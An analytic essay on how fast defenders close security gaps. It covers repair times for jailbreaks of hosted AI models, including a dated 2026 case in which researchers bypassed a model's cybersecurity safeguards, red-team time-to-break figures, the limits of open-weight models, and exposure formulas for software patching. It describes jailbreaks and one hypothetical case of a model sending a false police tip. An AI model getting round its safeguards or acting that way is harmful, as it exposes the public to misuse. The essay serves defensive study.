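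The experiment measured how many examples a repair needs. It assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact, and it did not measure how long a company would take to notice one, approve a new classifier or put it into service. The models and attacks are also two years old. The result shows that a lack of examples need not delay a repair, but it can't be converted into a number of days.

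Ordinary users may also have harmless requests refused more often in practice than the tests showed. The best method hardly increased such refusals, but the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result.

A 15-fold reduction also protects less against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a variant worked 60% of the time before the repair and 4% after. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts still has a 56% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.96²⁰). Suspending the account after a few blocked attempts would help, as long as the attacker can't easily open another.

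Peng and colleagues write that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause serious harm. Rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, because the developer can then learn from the first few. It may protect against an attacker who needs weeks of help from the model, since the developer has time to notice, but it can't retract a complete answer that somebody has already saved.

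### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The dates of one repair to a leading model are unusually well documented in public because the US government intervened. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

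The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), and Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the bypass | 0–2 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary | 2 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic takes them offline | 3 |
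| 16 June | The first talks end without agreement | 7 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| 27 June | Some agencies consider Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the NSA have yet to agree | 18 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 21 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | **22** |

On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

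Attackers could therefore have used the technique on Fable 5 for about three days. Withdrawing the model ended that exposure less than five hours after the directive, long before a repair was available. No patch or vaccine has ever reached all its users that fast. But the withdrawal also stopped legitimate work. Axios reports that developers found automated jobs frozen halfway and that companies rushed to switch to rival models.

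The fix was a new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed both were extremely strong. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, though it may be worse.

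Anthropic does not say how well the classifier blocks variants of the technique or how many additional harmless requests it flags. The 99% figure can be compared with Peng's result for familiar strategies, where attack success fell by 99.6%, but not with the result for variants.

### Engineering time and approval time

The ban lasted 18 days, from the directive to the lifting of the controls, though news reports usually describe it as a two-week ban, as in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The response time, from Amazon's report to the return of Fable 5, was 20 to 22 days. All of these periods include negotiations and government review, so none of them is the time Anthropic needed to build the repair.

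The public dates give only an upper limit on how long the engineering took. By 27 June, some agencies had decided that Fable 5 could safely return. If they based that decision on the new classifier, Anthropic had built it no more than 18 days after the first possible report, and at least the last three days before the controls were lifted were spent getting the remaining approvals. The engineering may have taken only a few days, but nobody has published the date when the classifier was ready.

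The start date is also in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. If Anthropic at first considered the flaw too minor to repair, its engineers may not have started until 12 June or later, in which case the fix took even less time to build.

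Other developers might take longer. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards, and it had a strong commercial reason to hurry while its best model was offline. A small company told privately about a jailbreak would have fewer staff and less pressure to hurry, though it wouldn't have to wait for the Pentagon.

### How serious was the flaw?

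Officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that the company could have avoided the export controls by moving to fix the problem or pausing access.

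Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Fable 5 had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from this technique, because the other models stayed online.

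Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents and that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask.

The public evidence on Amazon's report favours Anthropic. An outside expert who read the report agreed with the company, and the government has not published evidence that the technique unlocked the model's full abilities. But the other five companies' findings aren't public either, and Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, and it didn't mention the exploit code until 18 days later. Anthropic also lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. So a safeguard probably failed in that one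 case, even if an attacker would have gained nothing from it.

The larger disagreement is over whether a harmless bypass is evidence that more dangerous ones are possible. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users can easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the model could pose a foreseeable risk to national security. Anthropic replies that it set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak can get some of those requests answered without unlocking anything dangerous, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June. The reported bypass is therefore weak evidence of a worse one, though testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak within three weeks is not strong evidence that none exists.

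After the dispute, Anthropic and several other companies drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 overall, whatever its other scores.

A jailbreak can therefore become less severe even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical model that a user tricks into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of Java software. When Log4Shell became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious because no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. So a count of open jailbreaks doesn't measure how much extra danger they create.

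### Why other repairs are hard to date

Outsiders rarely learn when a company fixed a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but first require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They conclude that policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly companies respond, and they want an independent organisation to collect reports and publish how long fixes take for each model.

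Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Even FAR.AI finds that companies alone decide when to make repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. Outside researchers who want access to these companies' programmes and models would benefit from more open rules, but the terms they quote are the companies' own.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. About ten months later, in August 2026, he had received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, and only repeating the test would show whether it still worked, so this case doesn't provide a measured repair time.

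When a developer decides which jailbreak reports are valid, its average repair time covers only the ones it accepts. Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had broken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only publicly available information. By that account there was nothing to repair, so the report would not count toward the average.

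Companies have made few verifiable promises about speed. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately after it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The promise on countermeasures sets no limit on how long Anthropic can take to confirm the severity or finish the work. Under CISA's three-day deadline, by contrast, US agencies must finish the repair by a set date.

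Under the draft severity scale, a jailbreak would get a higher rating if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks in general "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng's results support them for the six strategies in the experiment. Neither side gives the repair times for real products that would settle the question.

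More dates may come from the reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic opened after the Fable 5 dispute. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement and publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company.

Fixing a safeguard's side effects can take longer than blocking a jailbreak. Fable 5's biology safeguards also switched users to a weaker model when they asked harmless questions, for example about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut these switches by about 85%. The update came 59 days after the release, although the model was offline for 19 of them. The biology safeguards are separate from the new cybersecurity classifier, so this delay doesn't show how long that classifier kept flagging too many coding requests.

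### When nobody notices

All these repair times are counted from when someone notices the problem, which may be long after it began. For example, an AI model might send a false tip to a police website during one of its developer's tests, without any jailbreak, and the developer might tell the police two months later.

Those two months would include the time the developer took to notice and the time it then took to tell the police, so the detection delay would be at most two months. A developer's own tests are also probably easier to check than the conversations of millions of customers. A successful jailbreak would probably be harder to find, since the user has a reason to hide it.

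Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can study jailbreaks. If it noticed a jailbreak 60 days after the first use, the earliest conversations might already have been deleted, unless something had flagged them at the time. Investigators would then know only that the jailbreak had been in use for at least 30 days. Deleted logs cause the same problem in investigations of network intrusions.

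### How long a model takes to break

Published figures in hours or minutes usually measure how long a skilled tester needs to find a jailbreak, not how long it stays open. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports such times from Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for most of the leading companies.

| What the team compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
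|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older) | Over 7 hours (newer) |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies calls the measure rough. The times depend on the testers' skill and on which attacks they already know. The testers broke the older model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, so its developer had left a known jailbreak open. The increase to over seven hours is real progress, although Davies's team had still broken every model it had tried. He credits the increase to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models.

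A model that takes a long time to break can also take a long time to repair. Suppose an attacker needs seven hours to find a new jailbreak, and the developer needs ten days to notice and block each one. If the attacker starts looking for the next jailbreak as soon as the last one stops working, the model is open to that attacker for 240 of every 247 hours, or 97% of the time. If the developer responded in one hour, the share would fall to 12.5%. Each repair may also make the next jailbreak harder to find, which would lower the share further.

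### Models that nobody can recall

These repairs are possible because the user's request passes through the developer's servers. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Davies notes that people who can change the weights directly can remove any guardrails.

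Once a developer has published a model's weights, each step of the repair cycle fails for the copies people already have. The developer can't see how people use those copies, so it may never learn of a jailbreak. It can publish a safeguard classifier, but the person running the model can leave it out. It can release a safer version, but the old one keeps working, and removing the weights from a website doesn't delete downloaded copies.

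Ordinary software patches also depend on users installing them, and most users eventually do because the patch protects them. A safeguard on an AI model mainly protects other people, and the person who has to install it may be the person it is meant to stop. Most honest users may install it while no attacker does, however much time passes. In the Android chain, by contrast, even the slowest phone maker can eventually reach most of its customers.

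If the US government had issued its June directive about an open-weight model, the developer could have stopped new downloads from its own site but could not have taken existing copies offline. That permanence also protects companies that rely on a downloaded model from losing it overnight, as Fable 5's customers did, and lets defenders keep using it whatever its developer or a government decides.

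Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a developer can study how people misuse a hosted model before anyone publishes the weights of a similar one. Once the weights are public, defenders have to rely on measures outside the model. Software vendors can patch the flaws it can find, and health authorities can prepare for the pathogens it might help someone make, but this takes as long as patches and vaccines usually do.

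## Turning a delay into an estimate of exposure

The length of a delay is a poor guide to the harm it allows. For example, the repair for the Fable 5 bypass took about three weeks, but attackers could use the bypass for only about three days. To estimate the harm, an analyst needs to know how many targets are unprotected each day and how often attackers succeed against an unprotected one.

### The basic formula

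The expected number of successful attacks is

E = M × [r(a) × U(a) + … + r(b) × U(b)]

- M is the number of targets at the start.
- U(t) is the share of them still unprotected on day t.
- r(t) is the attack rate, the average number of successful attacks per day on one unprotected target. If attackers try each open machine twice a day and one attempt in 2,000 works, r is 0.001.
- a is the first day of attacks, and b is the last day or the end of the period that interests the analyst.

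If the attack rate is the same every day, the formula becomes

E = M × r × D

where D is the number of exposed days per target, or the area under the survival curve between a and b. Qualys calls M × D "Risk Mass" and counts it in exposure-days. A flaw on 400 machines produces 400 exposure-days if the owner patches them all after one day, and 40,000 if it takes 100 days.

The attack rate, r, is usually the least certain number in the formula, but you can often compare delays without knowing it. If r is constant over time, halving the delay, D, halves the expected number of attacks, whatever the value of r.

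### A worked example from the 2025 patching curve

Qualys's survival curve provides values for U, with the KEV listing as day 0. In 2025, 35% of instances (one flaw on one machine) were still open on day 28 and 9% after a year. A simple curve through these figures assumes that owners never fix 9% of instances and fix the other 91% at a constant rate k:

U(t) = 0.09 + 0.91 × e^(−kt)

Setting U(28) to 0.35 gives k = ln(0.91 / 0.26) / 28, or about 0.045 a day. Adding up the curve from day a to day b gives the exposed days per instance:

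D = 0.09 × (b − a) + (0.91 / k) × (e^(−ka) − e^(−kb))

Suppose attacks start on day 5 and the estimate runs to day 90. The 9% of instances that are never fixed contribute 0.09 × 85 = 7.65 days and the others contribute 15.9 days, for a total of about 23.5 exposed days per instance. If attacks instead start seven days before the listing, counting every instance as open during those seven days gives a total of about 35.1 days.

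| Attacks | Fixing | Exposed days from fixable instances | From never-fixed instances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 to 90 | As in 2025 | 15.9 | 7.65 | **23.5** |
| Day −7 to 90 | As in 2025 | 26.4 | 8.7 | **35.1** |
| Day 5 to 90 | Twice as fast | 6.5 | 7.65 | **14.1** |
| Day 5 to 90 | As in 2025, but owners fix every instance | 17.5 | 0 | **17.5** |
| Day 5 to 365 | As in 2025 | 16.3 | 32.4 | **48.7** |
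| Day 5 to 365 | Twice as fast | 6.5 | 32.4 | **38.9** |
| Day 5 to 365 | As in 2025, but owners fix every instance | 17.9 | 0 | **17.9** |

With 1,000 instances and an attack rate of 0.001 a day, the totals are also the expected numbers of successful attacks.

Doubling the fixing rate cuts exposure up to day 90 by only 40%, and over half of what remains comes from instances that nobody fixes. Over a year, fixing those instances would reduce exposure far more than fixing all the others twice as fast. The one-year figures are less reliable, however, because Qualys's counts suggest that the 9% may be too high.

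The estimate depends much more on when the attacks start than on when they end. Moving the start 12 days earlier, from day 5 to day −7, adds 11.5 exposed days. Moving the end 12 days later, from day 90 to day 102, adds only 1.2, because few instances are still open by then.

The assumption of a constant fixing rate doesn't quite fit the measured curve. The formula puts 75.5% of instances open on day 7, when Qualys measured 68.1%, and 10.6% open on day 91, when it measured 20.6%. Joining the measured points gives about 29 exposed days between day 5 and day 90, almost a quarter more than the formula gives. A likely reason for the mismatch is that owners patch the easy machines first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer.

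### When attack rates change

The attack rate rarely stays the same, and it usually rises sharply after a flaw's disclosure. An analyst can allow for this by calculating the periods before and after disclosure separately:

E = M × (r₀ × D₀ + r₁ × D₁)

Here r₀ and D₀ are the attack rate and exposed days before disclosure, and r₁ and D₁ are those after it.

One example is Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. They were using it 30 days before disclosure. The average organisation in Qualys's data had about 400 vulnerable machines, which makes 12,000 exposure-days over those 30 days. Qualys counts another 20,800 after disclosure, so more than a third of the exposure came before anyone could install a patch.

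But if attackers attacked each open machine ten times as often after disclosure, the earlier period accounts for only about 5% of the expected attacks. The average also doesn't apply equally to everyone, because attackers used Follina against chosen targets before disclosure, including Tibetan organisations, and ransomware gangs took it up later. A likely target of espionage should therefore use a much higher r₀ than an ordinary company.

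### When one success is catastrophic

Sometimes a single success does nearly all the damage, for example if it gives an attacker the key to every customer's data. The chance of at least one success is then more useful than the expected number. If attacks are independent of one another, it is

P = 1 − e^(−E)

For the 1,000 instances with an attack rate of 0.001, the expected number of successes (E) is 23.5, so at least one is practically certain. Doubling the fixing rate lowers E to 14.1, and at least one success is still practically certain. With an attack rate of 0.00001, the probability of at least one success (P) is 21%, and doubling the fixing rate lowers it to 13%. Faster patching therefore does little to prevent a catastrophic first success unless attacks are already rare.

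Even at the lower attack rate, the never-fixed instances alone give a 7% chance of at least one successful attack by day 90, so patching other machines faster can't bring the risk below 1%. To do that, an organisation has to find the neglected machines, take them offline or make sure that breaking into one doesn't give access to the key.

### Lohn's model of layered defences

So far, each target has been counted as either protected or open. A company network usually has several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions, and defenders can notice an intruder at each one. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a strategy in which each layer only has to delay the attacker long enough for defenders to find and remove them.

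The chance that one attempt gets through every layer unnoticed is

e^(−λτn)

where λ is the rate at which defenders detect an intruder, τ is the time an attacker needs to get through one layer, and n is the number of layers. The product λτ is the ratio of detection speed to attack speed. It equals 1 if defenders take two days on average to detect an intruder and the attacker needs two days per layer. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

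L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

The table applies these formulas to ten layers and 1,000 attempts.

| Detection speed ÷ attack speed (λτ) | One attempt gets through one layer | One attempt gets through ten layers | At least one of 1,000 gets through ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30% | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.0045% | 4.4% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.034% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.67% | 99.9% |

If attackers become 25% faster and defenders don't, the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.8. An attempt is then about 1.2 times as likely as before to get through a single layer, but 7.4 times as likely to get through all ten, because the advantage multiplies at each layer. A small change in relative speed can therefore have the same effect as a large increase in the number of attacks.

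Adding layers also helps the defender, and three more would more than cancel the attackers' gain in speed. With a ratio of 1, about 21 layers keep the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds at 0.1%, and 35 layers do the same for a trillion attempts. Lohn concludes that modest improvements in defence can offset exponential growth in attacks.

If attack and detection both become four times as fast, the ratio stays the same, but attackers can make four times as many attempts in the same period. In the example, that raises the chance of a breach from 4.4% to 16.6%, and two more layers would bring it down to 2.4%. (Lohn's formula for the number of attempts also makes each attempt last longer when detection improves. This looks like a slip, since faster detection cuts attempts short, but the fourfold increase doesn't depend on it.)

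*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that defenders can be worse off overall even if they gain an advantage in each encounter. If the ratio rises to 1.1 while the number of attempts quadruples, the chance of a breach still increases from 4.4% to 6.5%. Lohn points out that defenders can also slow attackers, for instance by locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring human approval for large file transfers. This raises τ, which improves the ratio even if detection is no faster.

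Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so a layer they have broken stays broken for them until the defenders detect them. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and defenders detect 5% of attempts. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is just under 5%. By the same formula, doubling the number of attackers raises it to about 9%, but halving the detection rate to 2.5% makes a breach practically certain. The accuracy of an estimate from this model therefore depends on how accurately the detection rate is measured, and few organisations know theirs to within a factor of two.

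### Queueing models of the attack surface

A patching curve follows a fixed set of flaws, but an organisation keeps acquiring new ones. Several papers from 2026 treat open flaws as a queue, which flaws join when found or created and leave when patched. If flaws arrive faster than the team can patch them, the queue grows and each patch takes longer to arrive. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) uses discovery and patching dates to estimate a team's effective size and capacity. An organisation could do the same with its own records.

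*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers to the queue. In its model, a flaw leaves the queue when someone patches it or first exploits it. The patching rate is fixed, but the exploitation rate grows with the number of open flaws, which the paper calls the attack surface. The paper calculates the long-run average attack surface with and without a fourfold speed-up from AI.

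| | No AI | AI for attackers only | AI for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws per unit of time | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Patching capacity per unit of time | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Expected attack surface | 42.48% | **80.54%** | 42.48% |
| Exploits per unit of time | 2.06 | 13.23 | **8.24** |
| Fewest exploits that keep the queue steady | 2.5 | 17.5 | 10 |

The average number of open flaws nearly doubles when only attackers speed up. Exploits increase more than sixfold because there are more open flaws and attackers exploit each one faster. The percentages are relative to a reference size that the paper doesn't give, so 80.54% doesn't mean that four fifths of all machines are open to attack.

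When both sides speed up equally, everything happens four times as fast. The average number of open flaws stays the same, and so does the share that attackers exploit, at about 41%. But four times as many flaws pass through the queue in each unit of time, so attackers exploit four times as many.

The last row of the table is a check on these results. In the long run, flaws must leave the queue as fast as they join it. If 5 arrive and the team patches at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, yet the paper reports 2.06. The published exploit rates are too low in all three cases, perhaps because the calculation capped the length of the queue. When arrivals and departures balance, the attackers-only case has 75% more open flaws instead of 90%, and 7 times as many exploits instead of 6.4. The direction of the results holds, but the exact figures are unreliable.

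The result for equal speed-ups also depends on AI quadrupling the number of new flaws. If AI made patching and exploitation four times as fast but flaws still arrived at 5 per unit of time, the team could patch them faster than they came in, and exploits in the same model would fall to about 0.1 per unit of time. The number of exploits therefore depends heavily on whether AI keeps adding flaws or mainly finds old ones sooner.

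Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, argues that a better search tool can cause a temporary surge by working through old flaws, but the long-run flow depends on how quickly developers introduce new ones. He measures the exposure window as the time needed for a fix minus the time needed for an exploit, or zero if the fix comes first. If a fix takes 43 days and an exploit 20, the window is 23 days. If AI halves the time for the exploit, the window grows to 33 days. He counts both times from when someone discovers the flaw and assumes the exploit comes after that, so the formula leaves out attackers who already had an exploit by then.

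Faghani also simulates how break-ins spread through a network of 260 connected systems. He concludes that dividing a network into segments can limit the spread more than faster repair does when a few hubs connect most of the systems. In his table for such a network, however, faster repair worked better. His measure of spread was 0.84 with no extra defences, 0.79 with weaker links between systems and 0.59 with twice the repair capacity. Combining the two defences reduced it to 0.55. The inputs are invented, as he acknowledges, so the ranking could differ in a real network.

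### When attackers attract more attackers

In a third model, a flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open, because each active attacker draws in others. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected number of exploits per flaw before the patch. That number is finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than defenders clear the patching queue.

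| Rate per unit of time | Baseline | AI doubles selected rates on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Patching capacity minus new flaws | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | **34** | **Unlimited** |

Most flaws are exploited a limited number of times, but the average is unlimited because a few flaws stay open so long that their totals dominate it. In practice, attackers would run out of vulnerable machines or lose interest. Cosandal and colleagues also model fading interest, which keeps the average from growing without limit.

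The doubling applies to how fast attackers attract others, but not to how fast they finish and leave or how fast new flaws appear. If every rate in the model doubled, the expected number of exploits per flaw would still be 34, but they would happen in half the time. The models of Yun and Cosandal therefore disagree about equal speed-ups mainly because they speed up different things. A forecast that assumes AI helps both sides equally should list the rates it changes.

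### Where the assumptions fail

The basic formula is easiest to use when rates are constant, targets are alike and attacks are independent.

Assuming a constant fixing rate understates late exposure, and not only for Qualys's customers. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repairs were much more common than a constant rate would predict. A few old flaws can keep the backlog high for a long time, so a quiet month is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

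Assuming a constant attack rate can have the same effect, because attacks come in clusters. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) distinguishes clusters with a common cause, such as a flaw in widely used software, from those caused by feedback, in which one incident leads to another. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) describes how researchers moved from models with unrelated attacks to ones in which attacks spread like a disease.

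*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) models the rate of attacks as rising temporarily after each attack and after the publication of a flaw. If each attack triggers an average of 0.5 others, one initial attack leads to an average of two in total, including itself (1 / (1 − 0.5)), so an estimate that counts only initial attacks would be half the true number.

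Models can also overestimate the spread, because some of what looks like contagion is many attackers reacting to the same news. Boumezoued and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which each attack triggered 0.71 others. A model that ignored the publication of flaws estimated 1.04, which would mean that chains of attacks can grow without end. Including publications brought the estimate to 0.69.

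Dependence between attacks can make the worst case much worse, even though it doesn't change the expected number of break-ins, provided that the attack rate is right. Suppose each of 1,000 targets has a 0.1% chance of a break-in, so the expected number is one. If the targets are independent, the chance of more than five break-ins is less than 0.1%. If they all run the same software and an attack breaks into either all of them or none, there is a 0.1% chance of losing all 1,000. That loss could bankrupt an insurer that had set aside money for five claims, which would probably be enough if the targets were independent.

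AI agents can produce this kind of dependence quickly. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of agents against newly published flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents broke into the first system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Treating those compromises as independent events would badly underestimate the chance of another such campaign.

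Layers of defence can also fail together. In an earlier paper, *Defense in Depth* (2019), Lohn adds a factor for layers that share a weakness. Suppose five attackers face ten layers, each of which fails 43% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one attacker gets through all ten is about 0.1%. If each layer after the first is 20% more likely to fail once the earlier ones have failed, that chance is about five times as high.

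Similarity among attackers lowers the chance of at least one breach. If 1,000 attackers all use the same method, a defence that stops one will probably stop the rest, so treating the attackers as independent overestimates that chance. Lohn thought this would help defenders because hackers form close communities. AI may weaken that advantage if it lets each attacker try something different.

Finally, targets differ in how often attackers strike them and how long they stay open. Suppose a company has 900 laptops and 100 servers that face the internet:

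| | Number | Exposed days each | Successful attacks per exposed day | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 900 | 17.5 | 0.0005 | 7.9 |
| Servers | 100 | 77.5 | 0.0055 | 42.6 |
| Calculated separately | 1,000 | – | – | **50.5** |
| Calculated from averages | 1,000 | 23.5 | 0.001 | **23.5** |

The averages miss more than half of the expected attacks because the machines that attackers strike most often are also the slowest to patch. If attackers preferred the laptops, the averages would overstate exposure. Network equipment is often exposed to the internet and slow to patch, so the averages probably understate exposure for many companies. Companies can avoid much of this error by calculating exposure separately for each type of machine and adding the results.

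## Forecasting exposure to a new AI-enabled attack

An attack that nobody has carried out yet has no delays to measure, so a forecaster has to borrow figures from older threats and adjust them. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Describe the attack, the people or machines at risk, and what would stop it.
2. Choose a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the starting figures.
3. Split the delay into stages.
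4. Adjust each stage for AI, on the attackers' side as well as the defenders'.
5. Estimate the chance that no countermeasure comes at all.
6. State a range.
7. Record the forecast so that somebody can score it.

### Describing the attack

"An AI-powered cyberattack" is too vague to forecast. A usable description might be "criminals use AI agents to break into company networks through flaws in firewalls, within hours of each patch's release." This specifies the machines at risk, the countermeasure and the day the danger begins. If the agents log in with stolen passwords instead, patches won't stop them, and the forecast should cover how long companies take to notice an intruder.

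Campaigns like this have already happened. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign, reported in autumn 2025, that AI conducted almost entirely. It also lists reported attacks by August 2026 on several government organisations in one Asian country.

### Choosing a reference class

The table sets out delays from the five fields covered so far.

| Field | Interval measured | Typical delay | Tail | Who controls the fix | Testing needed | Slowest stage |
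|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | KEV listing to patched machine | About 17 days | About 9% open after a year | The vendor, then each owner | Little on laptops, more on servers and network equipment | Installation |
| Malware | New file to detection | Hours to a few days | Months for the hardest files | Antivirus firms | A check for false alarms | Recognising the file |
| Vaccines | Start of development to approval | About 11 years for projects that succeed; 11 months for COVID-19 | None for HIV after 43 years | Developers and regulators | Trials in thousands of people | Trials |
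| Cryptography | First serious weakness to removal from a major browser | 12 to 16 years | MD5 still exploitable in one protocol after 28 years | Everyone who uses the algorithm | Years of public attempts to break the replacement | Switching |
| Jailbreaks of hosted AI models | Report to repaired model | 20 to 22 days (one case) | No answer after ten months (one report) | The developer | Harmless requests as well as attacks | Noticing it, or getting approval |

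The rows cover different intervals, so ranking the fields by speed would be a mistake. The table is more useful for finding past cases where defenders faced the same obstacle. How long exposure lasts depends more on who has to act, how much testing the remedy needs and whether a remedy already exists than on whether the attack involves AI.

The software row fits the firewall campaign because each owner has to install a patch that already exists. But the row's figure of 17 days covers every kind of machine. Network equipment is a closer match, and the median there was 232 days for one heavily exploited flaw. Using the narrower class makes the forecast about 14 times longer, before any adjustment for AI, but that class has far fewer cases, so both forecasts are worth making. The choice of class hardly matters for the first few hours of the campaign, because in 2025, 88% of instances were still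 open on the day of the KEV listing.

A new jailbreak of a hosted model belongs in the last row, which contains only one well-dated repair, too few to give a range. Laptops that update themselves are a reasonable second class, because one company can likewise send out a fix with little work by users. The median for heavily exploited flaws in that class was under 14 days. Neither class applies if the jailbreak works on an open-weight model.

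For an engineered pathogen, the reference class depends on the biology. If researchers already know which part of the virus a vaccine should target, the best precedent is COVID-19. Bundibugyo Ebola is also a precedent, and its first purpose-made vaccine took 209 days just to reach an efficacy trial. If the virus persists in the body as HIV does, the reference class contains no successes. An attacker might also alter a pathogen to get around existing vaccines, so forecasts based on natural outbreaks are probably too optimistic.

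### Adjusting each stage for AI

AI rarely speeds up every stage equally. If stage i takes tᵢ days and AI makes it sᵢ times as fast, the new total is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + …

Take a countermeasure that needs 10 days for detection, 5 for design, 3 for testing and 40 for deployment.

| | Detection | Design | Testing | Deployment | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 | **58** |
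| Design ten times faster | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 40 | **53.5** |
| Everything but deployment ten times faster | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | **41.8** |
| Only deployment faster, by a factor of two | 10 | 5 | 3 | 20 | **38** |

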